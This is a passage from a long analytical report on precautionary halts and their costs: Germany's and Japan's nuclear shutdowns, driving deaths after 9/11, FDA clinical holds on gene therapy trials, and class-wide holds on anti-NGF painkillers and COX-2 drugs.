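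Coal and imports replaced most of the nuclear power that Germany lost through 2019, even after allowing for the renewables built because of the phase-out, as Deschenes (2022) writes in *Out of phase*. Germany's output from wind, solar and hydropower rose by 96 TWh between 2010 and 2017, far more than the nuclear output it lost. But if Germany would have built the same wind and solar plants anyway, keeping the reactors would have let it burn less coal, so only the renewables built because of the phase-out count as its substitute. To estimate these, the economists used a target that Germany raised after the decision, from 30 to 35 per cent of electricity by 2020, a difference of about 30 TWh a year.

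Newer work has not settled the figure. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), from a campaign group that supports nuclear power, estimates 24,000 early deaths and 950 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide by March 2026. Spread over 15 years, that is about 1,600 deaths a year, more than twice the dissertation's estimate. The last reactors closed after the economists' data ended, which may partly explain the difference. A recent preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, also uses hourly generation data and finds that the closures led to avoidable carbon emissions.

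### The accident that might have happened

Closing reactors also reduces the chance of a severe accident, and that benefit should be weighed against the cost. Jarvis and colleagues valued the risks of accidents and waste at $3 per megawatt-hour, in line with earlier studies. At that value, the benefit of the closures was only $0.2 billion a year. Raising the value tenfold increased the benefit to $2 billion, still well below their estimate of the cost.

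They also asked how likely an accident would have to be to justify the closures, assuming it would cost $750 billion, the top of the range they cite for Fukushima. If the closures cost $12 billion a year for 21 years, the chance of one such accident in Germany over that period would have to be about one in three. They cite an estimate that the world's reactors together have an even chance of a Fukushima-scale accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of those reactors, so if they were of average safety, the chance over 21 years would be about 1 per cent at most. If the closures cost €3 billion a year, the bottom of the published range, the required chance would be just under 10 per cent, still much higher than 1 per cent.

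Judged by expected costs, the accident risk does not justify the phase-out unless German reactors were far more dangerous than average or an accident would have cost many times more than Fukushima. This comparison is less relevant to the first weeks after the tsunami, when officials doubted the calculations that made an accident look unlikely. A three-month halt would cost roughly a quarter of the annual figure, or €0.75 billion to €2 billion, which is much easier to justify while experts check those calculations.

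### Higher bills and colder homes in Japan

*The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) studies people in Japan who used less electricity after the reactors shut down. It relies on differences between Japan's ten regions, each of which had one power company that needed government permission to change its prices. Before the Fukushima accident, the nuclear share of generation ranged from zero in Okinawa to 44 per cent in Hokkaido and Kansai, so the shutdown affected costs much more in some regions than in others. Between January 2011 and December 2014, household electricity prices rose by 38 per cent in the Tokyo region, 29 per cent in Kansai and 14 per cent in Okinawa.

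Neidell and colleagues compared monthly electricity prices, household spending on power, temperatures and deaths in 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. A 10 per cent price rise cut electricity use by about 3 per cent, after a delay of up to two months while bills arrived. People cut back more in winter than in summer. Freezing weather also killed more people when electricity cost more, mainly through heart and circulatory disease.

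They calculated that higher prices caused about 320 deaths a year in those cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. The cities had 28 per cent of Japan's population, and scaling the four-year total up to the whole country gives more than 4,500 deaths. This assumes that people elsewhere had similar weather and responded to prices in the same way.

Electricity prices also had other reasons to rise, which weakens the estimate. Oil passed $100 a barrel in 2012, partly because of unrest in the Middle East. The statistical model controls for changes that affected every city in the same month, which helps to isolate the effect of prices on deaths, but it does not show how much of the price rise the shutdown caused. The count of 320 deaths appears to attribute the whole rise to the shutdown. Okinawa had no reactors, yet its prices rose by 14 per cent. If prices everywhere would have risen that much anyway,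 the shutdown caused about 60 per cent of the increase in Tokyo and half of it in Kansai. The national toll might then be between 2,000 and 3,000. This is only a rough correction, because Okinawa is a small region that relies mostly on coal.

Campaigns urging people to save energy might also have reduced heating. Neidell and colleagues dealt with this by allowing each city's death rate to change from year to year for reasons other than price. They also cite a 2020 study by He and Tanaka, which found that the campaigns led to more deaths in hot weather. If the shutdown made those campaigns necessary, those deaths are a further harm from the halt. So are any deaths from the extra pollution, which the 4,500 does not include. The replacement fuel cost about 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65 per cent of Japan's economic output, by a government estimate.

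*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), an earlier version of the study, concluded that stopping the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The final version compares its estimates with 130 projected deaths from radiation and 1,232 from the evacuation by March 2015. Together these slightly exceed the 1,280 deaths it estimates for the 21 cities, so the claim that the halt was deadlier depends on the national figure. The comparison is also a poor test of the halt, because the people who died as a result of the accident would have died whatever Japan did with its other reactors. The halt should be judged against the future accidents it might have prevented, which the study does not estimate.

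### Driving instead of flying after September 11

The FAA closed US airspace to civilian aircraft on September 11, 2001, and let airlines resume flights two days later. Passenger miles were still 20 per cent lower that October than a year earlier, and 12 per cent lower in December. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer investigated whether some people who avoided flying had driven instead and died on the road. He cites an estimate that driving 12 miles is about as dangerous as flying nonstop from Boston to Los Angeles.

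Driving increased after the September 11 attacks. Traffic on rural interstate highways, where people make many of their long trips, had been growing by 1 per cent a year, but in the last three months of 2001 it was 5.2 per cent higher than a year earlier. Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes from October 2001 to September 2002 with the average for the previous five years, adjusted for a slight rise earlier in 2001. He found 1,505 more crashes than expected, with about 1,595 extra deaths, six times the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked flights. Both traffic and fatal crashes returned to normal after a year.

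The count begins in October, so it excludes deaths caused by closing the airspace. A rough figure for the closure can be scaled down from the first three months, when flying was about 16 per cent lower, equivalent to losing 15 full days of air travel, and about 336 extra people died on the roads. At the same rate, a two-day closure would have caused about 45 deaths. The true number could be lower, since many stranded travellers waited rather than driving. The months when people could fly but chose not to were probably far more harmful than the halt itself.

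After the 9/11 attacks, people avoided flying partly out of fear and partly because new security checks made short trips by air slower. In *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel* (2007), Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon compared airports that began screening checked bags at different times and found that the screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6 per cent. In *Driving Fatalities After 9/11* (2009), they allowed for weather and other influences and attributed as many as 2,300 road deaths to the response to the attacks.

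The estimates vary because nobody knows how many people would otherwise have died on the roads. Gigerenzer's first estimate for the last three months of 2001 was 353 extra deaths, but using the trend from 2000 to 2001 as the baseline gives 1,018. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* also objects that the argument may commit the ecological fallacy of drawing conclusions about individuals from population totals. National figures cannot show that the people who died would otherwise have flown. Gigerenzer acknowledges that other explanations are possible, though the timing and the jump in long-distance driving make the shift from flying a plausible cause.

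The same fear had different effects elsewhere. After bombs killed about 200 people on Madrid commuter trains in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but road traffic and fatal crashes fell too. Gigerenzer suggests that Spain's weaker car culture and better public transport may explain the difference. Londoners used the Underground less after the bombings of July 2005. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) links that change to accidents among cyclists.

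## FDA holds on gene therapy trials

The FDA has a reason to keep its clinical holds on gene therapy narrow, because a patient who loses a place in a trial may have only a risky transplant to fall back on, or no treatment at all. But many of these treatments use related viruses to carry genes into cells, so a cancer in one trial can indicate a risk in others. In January 2003 the FDA stopped trials by many sponsors because they used the same kind of virus in the same kind of cell. Most of its other well-known gene therapy holds applied to a single company or institution.

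### How a viral vector can cause cancer

A viral vector is a modified virus that delivers a gene to a cell. Many early vectors came from retroviruses, which insert their genes into the cell's chromosomes. When the cell divides, both new cells inherit the added gene, so one treatment could last for life. But researchers could not choose where in the chromosomes the gene would be inserted.

A retroviral vector carries an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that makes nearby genes more active. If the vector lands near a gene that promotes cell growth, the enhancer can switch that gene on when it should be off. According to *Development of Safer Gene Delivery Systems*, an enhancer can do this from a considerable distance. The cell may then multiply, and further mutations can make its descendants cancerous. Biologists call this process insertional mutagenesis.

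A dangerous insertion is rare in any one cell, but a patient receives millions of altered cells. Christof von Kalle, who analysed cells from a French trial, calculated that about one insertion in 100,000 would land close enough to activate LMO2, a growth gene linked to leukaemia. Each child might have received 500 to 1,000 cells with such an insertion, according to *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (2003), from a panel that advises the US National Institutes of Health. Most of the children did not develop leukaemia, so other factors must have contributed to the cases that occurred.

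Two sponsors can use similar vectors to deliver different genes for different diseases, and either vector can insert itself near LMO2. A cancer in one sponsor's trial is therefore evidence about the other's product, but the strength of that evidence depends on what else the products share. Blood stem cells are riskier targets than mature blood cells because they live longer and multiply more. The added gene may help altered cells grow. The disease can also matter, because altered cells multiply more easily in a patient who has few healthy cells of the same kind.

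### From three trials to thirty

Children with X-SCID, an inherited immune disorder, have almost no defence against infection and usually die in their first year without treatment. Alain Fischer's team at the Necker Hospital in Paris took blood stem cells from 11 of them, added the gene they lacked with a retroviral vector, and returned the cells. Nine of the children recovered working immune systems. *Gene Therapy Trials Halted* (Pollack, 2003) recounts the decade of gene therapy failures that came before this result.

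In August 2002 a boy in the French trial developed an illness resembling leukaemia, almost three years after his treatment. The FDA had no authority over that trial, but it stopped the three most similar US trials, two for X-SCID and one for a related disorder, ADA-SCID. BioCentury reported that other gene therapy trials could continue.

That October an FDA advisory committee recommended letting the three trials proceed. Wilson and Simek summarise its reasoning in *FDA's Biological Response Advisory Committee* (2002). A transplant from a half-matched donor saved up to 90 per cent of newborns with the disorder but only 50 to 75 per cent of older babies and children, and many survivors kept getting infections. All the children in Fischer's trial were still alive.

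The committee also found little reassurance in the clean record of earlier trials. Perhaps 40 or 50 US trials had used retroviruses to put genes into stem cells, in more than 100 patients, without causing a cancer. But most had worked poorly or not at all and, in the words of the summary, "if no gene transfer occurs, gene therapy is safe". Fischer's trial may have been the first effective enough to reveal the cancer risk.

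The FDA learned of a second leukaemia in December, before the US trials had restarted. This boy had also fallen ill 34 months after treatment, and in both boys the vector had inserted itself in or near the gene LMO2. The NIH's advisers had concluded earlier that month that the first case was a random event, but that was hard to believe after two cases involving the same gene.

After studying the matter for a month, the FDA put a hold on every active US trial that used retroviral vectors in blood stem cells, "irrespective of the disease condition". Third World Network's *US Suspends Gene Therapy Trials* (2003) reproduces the announcement of January 14. Reports give the number of trials as 27 or 30. Philip Noguchi, who ran the FDA's gene therapy office, told the NIH's advisers that the agency had stopped "an additional 27 trials" after the first three, for a total of 30. These were about 15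 per cent of US gene therapy trials and half of those that used retroviruses, according to Pollack.

The FDA had reviewed side effects reported from all US retroviral trials and found no leukaemia caused by a vector. Noguchi said the agency saw no evidence that patients in the 27 trials were at risk. The agency widened the hold because of how the French cancers had started, through a mechanism that could also occur in patients without X-SCID.

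### Where other authorities drew the line

The FDA limited its hold to trials using stem cells. The NIH went further, urging researchers to stop using retroviral vectors in any blood-forming or blood cells, because nobody had yet established which type of cell had become cancerous. The NIH could only advise, but hospital review boards often treated its advice as binding. Carl June, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, stopped an HIV trial that used mature T cells, although there had been no leukaemia cases in hundreds of patient-years among people given such cells.

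A wide halt could also do more harm than it prevented. Steven Rosenberg of the National Cancer Institute asked the NIH's advisers to consider patients with advanced melanoma, who typically lived for less than a year. A leukaemia that takes three years to develop is a small risk for them if the treatment has any chance of working.

Germany's gene therapy regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2002), had gone further after only one case. In September 2002 it announced that no more patients should receive retrovirally modified cells of any kind until further decisions. A leukaemia in mice had added to its concern. By February 2003 it was judging trials individually. It let a trial that used donated immune cells continue with a new consent form, but kept on hold a trial for chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder.

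Britain instead kept its own X-SCID trial open and admitted patients case by case. None of the five children treated there had shown signs of leukaemia, and the government's advisers thought withdrawing approval would be unethical, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK gene therapy report published*. A child in the British trial later developed leukaemia.

The FDA's boundary fitted the known mechanism best. It included trials for other diseases whose treatment posed a similar risk, but left out trials using mature cells, for which there was already some reassuring evidence. The NIH's wider boundary made sense only while the type of cell involved was in doubt. Researchers told the NIH's advisers in February that 85 to 90 per cent of the cells in the French preparations had carried the stem-cell marker and that none had been mature T cells.

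### How the trials resumed

The NIH's advisers recommended on February 10 that X-SCID trials accept only children for whom a transplant had failed or who had no suitable donor. They found too little evidence to stop any other retroviral trials, even those for other forms of SCID. The FDA's committee met on February 28 and gave different advice for each group:

- The two X-SCID trials should admit only patients who had run out of other options, while researchers spent another 18 months to two years studying the leukaemias.
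- The ADA-SCID trial could continue under less strict conditions, according to California Healthline's *FDA Panel Recommends ‘Severely Restricted’ Participation in Gene Therapy Trials*.
- The other 27 trials could resume if researchers told patients about the cancers and monitored them for leukaemia.

The committee voted 19 to 1 to let stem-cell trials proceed where patients had no acceptable alternative, according to the Tufts Journal's *FDA panel endorses resumption of some genetic trials*. The FDA had similarly offered in January to consider individual requests involving fatal or life-threatening diseases without a good alternative treatment. Sponsors had to tell new and existing patients about the two leukaemias and have a plan for detecting others.

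None of these conditions required a safer vector. The committee had already rejected a proposal to map where the vector had landed in each batch of cells before treatment, because nobody could do it. Instead, it recommended testing patients every three to six months to see whether the descendants of one altered cell were taking over. Such tests can catch a cancer early but can't prevent the insertion that starts it.

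When a third French child developed leukaemia, the FDA returned to a narrower hold, suspending only the three SCID trials. In March 2005 its advisers again recommended limiting X-SCID gene therapy to patients without reasonable alternatives and letting the ADA-SCID trial continue, according to California Healthline's *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends Resumption of One of Three Suspended Gene Therapy*. By then one of the French children had died of leukaemia. The committee's chair said the new data did not suggest a higher risk than before.

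### Later cancers and safer vectors

Five of the 20 children treated in the X-SCID trials developed leukaemia, four in France and one in Britain. *Murine Leukemias with Retroviral Insertions at Lmo2* reports that in four of the five the vector had inserted itself at LMO2. It also suggests that the leukaemias were mostly of T cells because children with X-SCID produce very few T cells, and altered stem cells tended to fill that gap.

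But similar harm later occurred in patients without X-SCID. In a trial for Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome, another inherited immune disorder, seven of ten patients suffered harm linked to insertions, according to *Insulators to Improve the Safety of Retroviral Vectors for HIV Gene Therapy*. *Current Advances in Retroviral Gene Therapy* describes two patients with chronic granulomatous disease who developed myelodysplasia, a bone marrow disorder that can lead to leukaemia. These cases support the FDA's decision to widen the hold regardless of disease. They count against the NIH advisers' view that the evidence justified restricting only X-SCID trials, although nobody had seen such cases in 2003.

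Researchers reduced the risk by changing the vector. At the NIH meeting in 2003, the virologist Naomi Rosenberg had suggested using fewer altered cells, replacing the virus's control sequences with ones that work only in the intended cells, and adding insulators, which limit an enhancer's effect on nearby genes. Another option was to delete the virus's enhancer, which produces a "self-inactivating" vector. Many later treatments used self-inactivating vectors made from lentiviruses, the group of retroviruses that includes HIV. These vectors still inserted genes into chromosomes, so a smaller risk remained.

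### Holds that followed one sponsor

The FDA has more often stopped one sponsor's trials than a whole class of trials, even when rivals were using related viruses. The features it treated as shared between products differed from case to case.

| Case | What the trials shared | What the FDA stopped | Related products that continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania, 2000 | The institute running them | All eight of its gene therapy trials | Other sponsors' adenovirus trials |
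| bluebird bio, early 2021 | One exact vector, BB305 | Trials for two blood diseases | Treatments with other lentiviral vectors |
| bluebird bio, August 2021 | One exact vector, Lenti-D | Its programme for a neurological disease | Trials with BB305 |
| Sarepta, 2025 | The vector's protein shell | Trials for a second muscle disease | Duchenne treatments with other shells |
| Regenxbio, 2026 | Similar products, patients and risk | Trials for two enzyme disorders | Regenxbio's own Duchenne treatment |

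Jesse Gelsinger, 18, died in September 1999 after his immune system reacted violently to the vector in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The vector was an adenovirus, a type that many other researchers were using. FDA inspectors investigated the death and found that staff at the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy had not stopped the trial when two earlier patients had severe reactions, had been late to report the deaths of two monkeys and had not properly documented some patients' consent, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*.

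In January 2000 the FDA suspended all eight of the institute's trials, as Halim reported in *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle*. They could resume once the institute proved that it could oversee them properly. Introgen, which had an adenovirus-based cancer treatment, told BioWorld that the FDA had let its trials continue because of its safety data. The FDA therefore stopped every trial at the institute but not every trial that used an adenovirus, which made sense if the main problem was the way the institute's staff worked.

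bluebird bio's first hold followed the vector into a second disease. In February 2021 the company suspended its sickle cell trials because one patient had acute myeloid leukaemia and another appeared to have myelodysplasia. The leukaemia cells contained the company's lentiviral vector, BB305. As MDedge pointed out, this raised suspicion but was only a correlation. The FDA placed holds on those trials and on others for beta thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia, because bluebird used BB305 for both diseases.

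Further tests showed that in the leukaemia cells the vector had inserted into a gene with no known role in the disease. The FDA lifted the holds in June, after bluebird showed that BB305 was not associated with the cancer, according to CGTLive's *FDA Lifts Hold on bluebird BB305 Studies* (2021). Defining the group by its exact vector also made it clear what evidence would lift the holds, because evidence that cleared BB305 in one disease applied directly to the other.

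Two months later the FDA stopped bluebird's programme for cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, a fatal brain disease of boys. It did so after a patient developed a bone marrow disorder, as Heidt reported in *Participant's Diagnosis Halts Gene Therapy Clinical Trial*. The earlier holds had not covered this treatment because it used a different lentiviral vector, Lenti-D. The FDA did not extend either set of holds to all lentiviral treatments.

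### Sarepta's shell and Regenxbio's tumour

Sarepta's case involved liver failure, not cancer. The company sells Elevidys, an approved gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Its vector is an adeno-associated virus (AAV), which mostly leaves the genes it carries outside the chromosomes. Two teenage boys died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. In June 2025, a 51-year-old man also died of acute liver failure in a Sarepta trial for a different disease, limb-girdle muscular dystrophy.

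On July 18, 2025, the FDA put Sarepta's limb-girdle trials on hold and asked the company to stop distributing Elevidys. It noted that the products had the same type of capsid, the virus's protein shell, known as AAVrh74. The agency treated the deaths as evidence against all of these products. It also revoked a "platform" designation that could have let Sarepta reuse data about the vector in later applications.

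Sarepta at first refused to stop distributing Elevidys, then paused US shipments within days. Before the end of July, the FDA concluded that the death of a boy in Brazil was unrelated to the treatment, then recommended resuming shipments for patients who could walk. In November, the FDA limited the approval to those patients and required its most prominent type of warning, about liver failure.

The FDA may have drawn the boundary too narrowly by basing it on the capsid. Large doses of AAV with other capsids have also been followed by liver injury, including in a trial by Astellas, one of the companies BioPharma Dive lists as having reported deaths after gene therapy. If the total dose of virus is the main cause, high-dose treatments from different companies carry the same hazard even when their capsids differ. The FDA nonetheless let rival Duchenne trials continue. One rival, Regenxbio, finished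 treating patients in its confirmatory trial the following June (Regenxbio, 2026).

By then, the FDA had also placed a hold on two other treatments, Regenxbio's RGX-111 for Hurler syndrome and RGX-121 for Hunter syndrome. Children with these syndromes lack an enzyme and can lose mental abilities. Both treatments use an AAV to deliver the missing gene to the central nervous system. A routine scan found a brain tumour in a five-year-old who had received RGX-111 four years earlier. The vector had inserted itself into the tumour cells' chromosomes, and a growth gene called PLAG1 was overactive.

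In January 2026 the FDA stopped trials of both treatments, citing a "shared risk" and similarities in the products and patients, according to Regenxbio (2026). Doctors had reported no tumours in the nine other patients given RGX-111 or the 32 given RGX-121. The company's chief executive, Curran Simpson, objected that the two were separate therapies and that delay would mean further decline for boys with Hunter syndrome. The hold came weeks before the FDA was due to decide whether to approve RGX-121 (Fierce Biotech, *FDA puts clinical hold on Regenxbio gene therapies weeks before approval ruling*).

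AAV treatments in general carry a known risk of inserting DNA near a cancer gene (MedCity News, 2026), so the FDA could have argued for a much wider hold. But Novartis kept selling Zolgensma, a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy that uses the same capsid as RGX-111. One tumour whose cause was still unproven was weak grounds for stopping a product that had already helped many children with a fatal disease. It was a better reason to pause a second experimental treatment that delivered a similar vector to the same part of the body.

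### Why holds tend to stop at the sponsor

Each FDA hold covers only one sponsor's application, so the agency must find grounds for every trial it stops and know which trials resemble the one that went wrong. After the French leukaemias, it identified the three US studies most like Fischer's in 2002 and, by January 2003, every US study that used retroviral vectors in blood stem cells.

Confidentiality makes it harder for anyone else to make the same comparison. The FDA is generally not allowed to reveal that a trial application exists unless the sponsor has already made that public. It does not usually announce which trials it has suspended, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Gene therapy trials under review following third cancer case*. It made no formal announcement when it suspended the SCID trials in 2005, according to California Healthline's *FDA Suspends Gene Therapy Experiments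 After Cancers Reported*.

FDA staff can compare confidential files from rival companies, so the agency can impose a wider hold even when the data are secret. But if the evidence comes from one company's unpublished data, the agency may be unable to show a rival why its trial has to stop. Outside scientists also can't easily point out a pattern or challenge a mistaken one. The FDA avoided this problem in 2003 because Fischer, whose trial was academic and who had no competing product to protect, shared his results quickly and scientists debated them in public.

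In January 2001, after Gelsinger's death, the FDA proposed publishing safety results, consent forms and monitoring procedures from gene therapy trials, according to California Healthline's *FDA Proposes New Rules for Gene Therapy Trials*. A plan for a *Gene Therapy Patient Tracking System* acknowledged that the agency's safety systems were largely organised around individual products, and aimed partly to make trends across related products easier to see.

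### Did the narrow holds leave out later harm?

The hold at Pennsylvania probably dealt with only part of the problem. A later inquiry found that researchers had not reported 652 serious adverse events in gene therapy trials, according to an article by Mae-Wan Ho and Joe Cummins, two critics of genetic engineering, that Third World Network reposted. If so, many institutions were reporting poorly. Enforcing the reporting rules better everywhere was a more suitable response than stopping every trial, since a missing report does not show that a treatment is dangerous.

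bluebird offers the clearest example of a hold that left out a more dangerous product. The early 2021 holds covered BB305, which tests then cleared, but not Lenti-D. FDA reviewers later counted three cases of myelodysplasia among patients who had received the Lenti-D treatment and raised wider questions about lentiviral vectors, according to the Pink Sheet's *Gene Therapy*. By 2024 doctors had found blood cancers in seven of the 67 boys treated in its trials.

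The Lenti-D vector drives its added gene with a strong control sequence from a mouse retrovirus, and that sequence can also activate neighbouring genes. BB305 uses sequences that work mainly in developing red blood cells. Stopping all of bluebird's lentiviral trials in February 2021 would have included Lenti-D, the product that warranted a hold, but for the wrong reason, and the FDA would probably have lifted the hold on it in June with the others. A hold on every vector with a strong viral control sequence would have matched the hazard better than one based on the company, the disease or the virus family.

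Even that would have protected only boys who had not yet been treated. An airline can stop flying an aircraft, but doctors can't remove an inserted gene from a patient's stem cells. For people already treated, the useful response to a cancer in a related trial is closer monitoring, which the FDA can require without halting any trials. The FDA later used class warnings about the risk of cancer after CAR-T treatments, which use genetically altered immune cells.

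The FDA's decision to include Regenxbio's second treatment, RGX-121, in its earlier hold looks better now than it did in January. In August 2026 the agency imposed another hold on RGX-121 after scans showed masses on the spines of five patients who had received it three to six years earlier. The company thought the masses were probably benign, and the patients had no symptoms (Alvarado, 2026, *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy*). Two months before this hold, FDA staff had dropped their suggestion that the company might need a placebo-controlled trial before approval (Gardner, 2026, *Regenxbio to resubmit gene therapy as FDA backtracks on another drug rejection*).

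The five patients were among the 32 whose record Simpson had cited in January as evidence that RGX-121 was safe. If tests show that the vector caused the masses, the FDA was right to treat the two products as sharing a risk. The agency would then have to ask whether the cause is limited to Regenxbio's products or could also affect other companies' AAV treatments for the brain and spinal cord.

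## Actions against whole classes of drugs

Most of the FDA's holds on gene therapy trials applied to only one sponsor each. But the agency twice stopped every company's trials of a new kind of painkiller, the first time after a company developing a rival to the original drug reported a single damaged hip. In other drug classes, regulators have kept most of the drugs on sale and changed their labels, or have removed just one drug.

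### What makes a drug class

Drugs form a class when they act on the same target in the body, have a similar chemical structure or use the same platform, such as a virus that carries a vaccine. A harm is a class effect if it comes from something the drugs share. If blocking a certain protein damages joints, any drug that blocks it might damage them at a high enough dose. If the harm comes from a feature of only one drug, such as how the body breaks it down, there is little reason to worry about the others.

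One drug can belong to several classes. The painkiller Bextra blocked an enzyme called COX-2 and was also a sulfonamide, a chemical group that some people are allergic to. Regulators have to work out which shared feature matters, often from trials that used different doses, patients and lengths of treatment.

### One damaged hip and three companies

Nerve growth factor is a protein that helps certain nerve cells survive and makes nerves more sensitive to pain after an injury. By 2010 Pfizer, Janssen and Regeneron were each testing an antibody that blocked it. They hoped to treat common conditions such as chronic back pain and osteoarthritis, in which the cartilage in a joint wears away. Pfizer's drug, tanezumab, was the furthest along in development.

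In April 2010 the FDA learned that some patients on tanezumab had needed joint replacements after unexpected joint damage. Nobody taking a placebo or a comparison drug had the same problem, according to the FDA's *Background Materials* (2012), and in several cases the damaged joint was not the one under study. In June the agency stopped Pfizer's trials of tanezumab for osteoarthritis and back pain but took no action against the two rival drugs.

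In December 2010 Janssen reported that bone had died in the hip of a patient taking its antibody, fulranumab, in a back-pain trial. The patient had no known history of osteoarthritis, so worsening of that disease was unlikely to be the cause. By the end of January 2011 the FDA had put all three companies' programmes on hold because it suspected a "drug class effect". It let trials continue in dying cancer patients with severe bone pain, because the benefit to them might outweigh the risk.

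This case gave the FDA stronger grounds for stopping two more companies than a single case usually would. It involved a different antibody from tanezumab but the same target, and it matched an unusual, irreversible harm that the FDA had already seen with tanezumab. Scientists also thought that nerve growth factor might help tissue to heal, which offered a possible explanation for the harm. Most of the patients had painful but nonfatal conditions, and many could take other drugs while the FDA investigated.

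### The 2012 vote and a second hold

Pfizer and Janssen each asked independent experts to re-examine every joint replacement in their trials. The experts found that most of the damage was rapidly progressive osteoarthritis, in which a joint breaks down unusually fast, rather than bone death. In Pfizer's trials, it was linked to taking tanezumab with nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), such as ibuprofen. The companies concluded that they could control the risk.

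The FDA arranged two reviews of its own and then held a public meeting, which is unusual for drugs still in trials. On March 12, 2012, its advisers voted 21 to 0 that there was a role for continuing to develop the drugs, according to Medscape's *FDA Panel Give the Green Light for more Anti NGF Testing* (2012). BioCentury's *Panel backs anti-NGF development for OA* (2012) reports that the advisers wanted the osteoarthritis trials to exclude regular NSAID use and add safeguards, but did not think the trials had to be limited to patients for whom other treatments had failed.

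Products were easier to compare under the class-wide hold than under the gene therapy holds, where confidentiality made comparison difficult. Three competitors presented their safety data to the same committee on the same day, and Janssen suggested that a single panel might judge joint damage for all three.

The FDA lifted the hold on tanezumab in August 2012. On December 14 it imposed another hold, on all antibodies against nerve growth factor, again with an exception for terminal cancer pain. This time the FDA was concerned about the sympathetic nervous system, which helps control heart rate and blood pressure. Other companies had seen changes to it in adult animals, according to The Irish Times' *Pfizer, Lilly to resume study testing pain drug after FDA lifts hold*.

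To resume the trials, Pfizer had to show how tanezumab affected these nerves and that patients could take it safely for the length of the trials. *Scientific strategies necessary to resolve FDA clinical hold on anti-nerve growth factor* (Bèlanger, Butt and colleagues, 2016) describes three studies in primates. The clusters of nerve cells shrank, but the cells did not die, the changes reversed and the animals' nerves kept working normally. The FDA lifted the second hold on tanezumab in March 2015. The two holds had stopped most tanezumab trials since mid-2010, except for about four months.

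### Why tanezumab failed

Pfizer ran three more osteoarthritis trials of tanezumab with lower doses, regular X-rays and strict limits on NSAIDs, but some patients' joints still broke down. FDA (2021) calculated that, compared with NSAIDs, the lowest dose caused one extra case of joint damage a year for every 43 patients, and twice that dose caused one for every 17. Of 33 cases in joints that had looked healthy on X-rays, 31 were in patients on tanezumab. FDA staff could not identify which patients were most at risk, and stopping the drug after severe damage did not seem to prevent further damage.

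Tanezumab's benefit was modest. Pfizer's *Briefing Document* (2021) reports that pain fell by at least half in about 50 per cent of patients on the lowest dose, compared with 36 per cent of those on a placebo. The drug was no better than NSAIDs.

Pfizer sought approval only for people who could not take other painkillers or had not been helped by them. Many of them had few options besides surgery or opioids, which can cause addiction and fatal overdoses. Pfizer argued that the joint damage was uncommon and not life-threatening, and it cited a survey in which patients feared dependence on opioids more than serious joint problems. FDA reviewers thought the survey had sampled the wrong patients and described the joint problems inadequately.

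In March 2021 the FDA's advisers voted 19 to 1 that Pfizer's plan for monitoring patients on tanezumab would not ensure that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. Most agreed that the safeguards in the trials had not worked, according to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Joint Meeting of the Arthritis Advisory Committee* (2021). The European Medicines Agency advised against approval that September. The FDA also turned the drug down, and Pfizer and its partner Eli Lilly abandoned it in October, according to Medthority's *Eli Lilly and Pfizer discontinue the global clinical development program for tanezumab* (2021).

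### Was it right to stop every company?

Later evidence supports the first class-wide hold. Dakin and colleagues reported in 2019 that Regeneron's antibody, fasinumab, also damaged joints, and more often at higher doses. Two different antibodies had caused the same harm, which suggests that their shared target was the cause. Regeneron stopped developing fasinumab in 2022. A recent meta-analysis, *Fasinumab for osteoarthritis*, concludes that it is uncertain whether the drug offers meaningful short-term relief.

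Tanezumab's rejection does not by itself prove that the hold was right, because a drug can be safe enough to test without being good enough to approve. A hold depends on whether a trial exposes its participants to an unreasonable risk, while approval depends on whether the drug would do more good than harm in ordinary use.

The decision to resume rested on a belief that was only partly correct. Taking NSAIDs with tanezumab makes joint damage two to three times as likely, but limiting NSAIDs did not remove the danger. Nobody could have known this without the later trials, but some participants suffered joint damage in them.

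The second hold looks less necessary in hindsight, because the nerve changes in Pfizer's studies were reversible and did not impair the animals. It was still reasonable to ask for those studies before giving the drugs to thousands more people with non-fatal conditions. The hold delayed development by 27 months and may have reduced competition. AbbVie, AstraZeneca and Janssen's parent company, Johnson & Johnson, stopped work on such drugs in the years after the first class-wide hold, according to Fierce Biotech's *Lilly, Pfizer stop development of osteoarthritis drug after FDA rejection*. The joint damage might have led them to stop even without a hold.

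### Vioxx, Bextra and Celebrex

Older NSAIDs block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 contributes to pain and inflammation, while COX-1 helps protect the stomach. Companies therefore developed drugs that mainly blocked COX-2, hoping to relieve pain with less stomach bleeding. By 2004 three were on sale in the United States: Merck's Vioxx and Pfizer's Celebrex and Bextra.

Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004, after a long trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. In a trial of Celebrex reported afterward, patients taking 400 milligrams a day had 2.5 times the risk of patients on a placebo, and those taking 800 milligrams had 3.4 times the risk. However, a nearly identical trial found almost no increase at 400 milligrams. Bextra had no long-term trials, but it had doubled the risk in patients recovering from heart bypass surgery.

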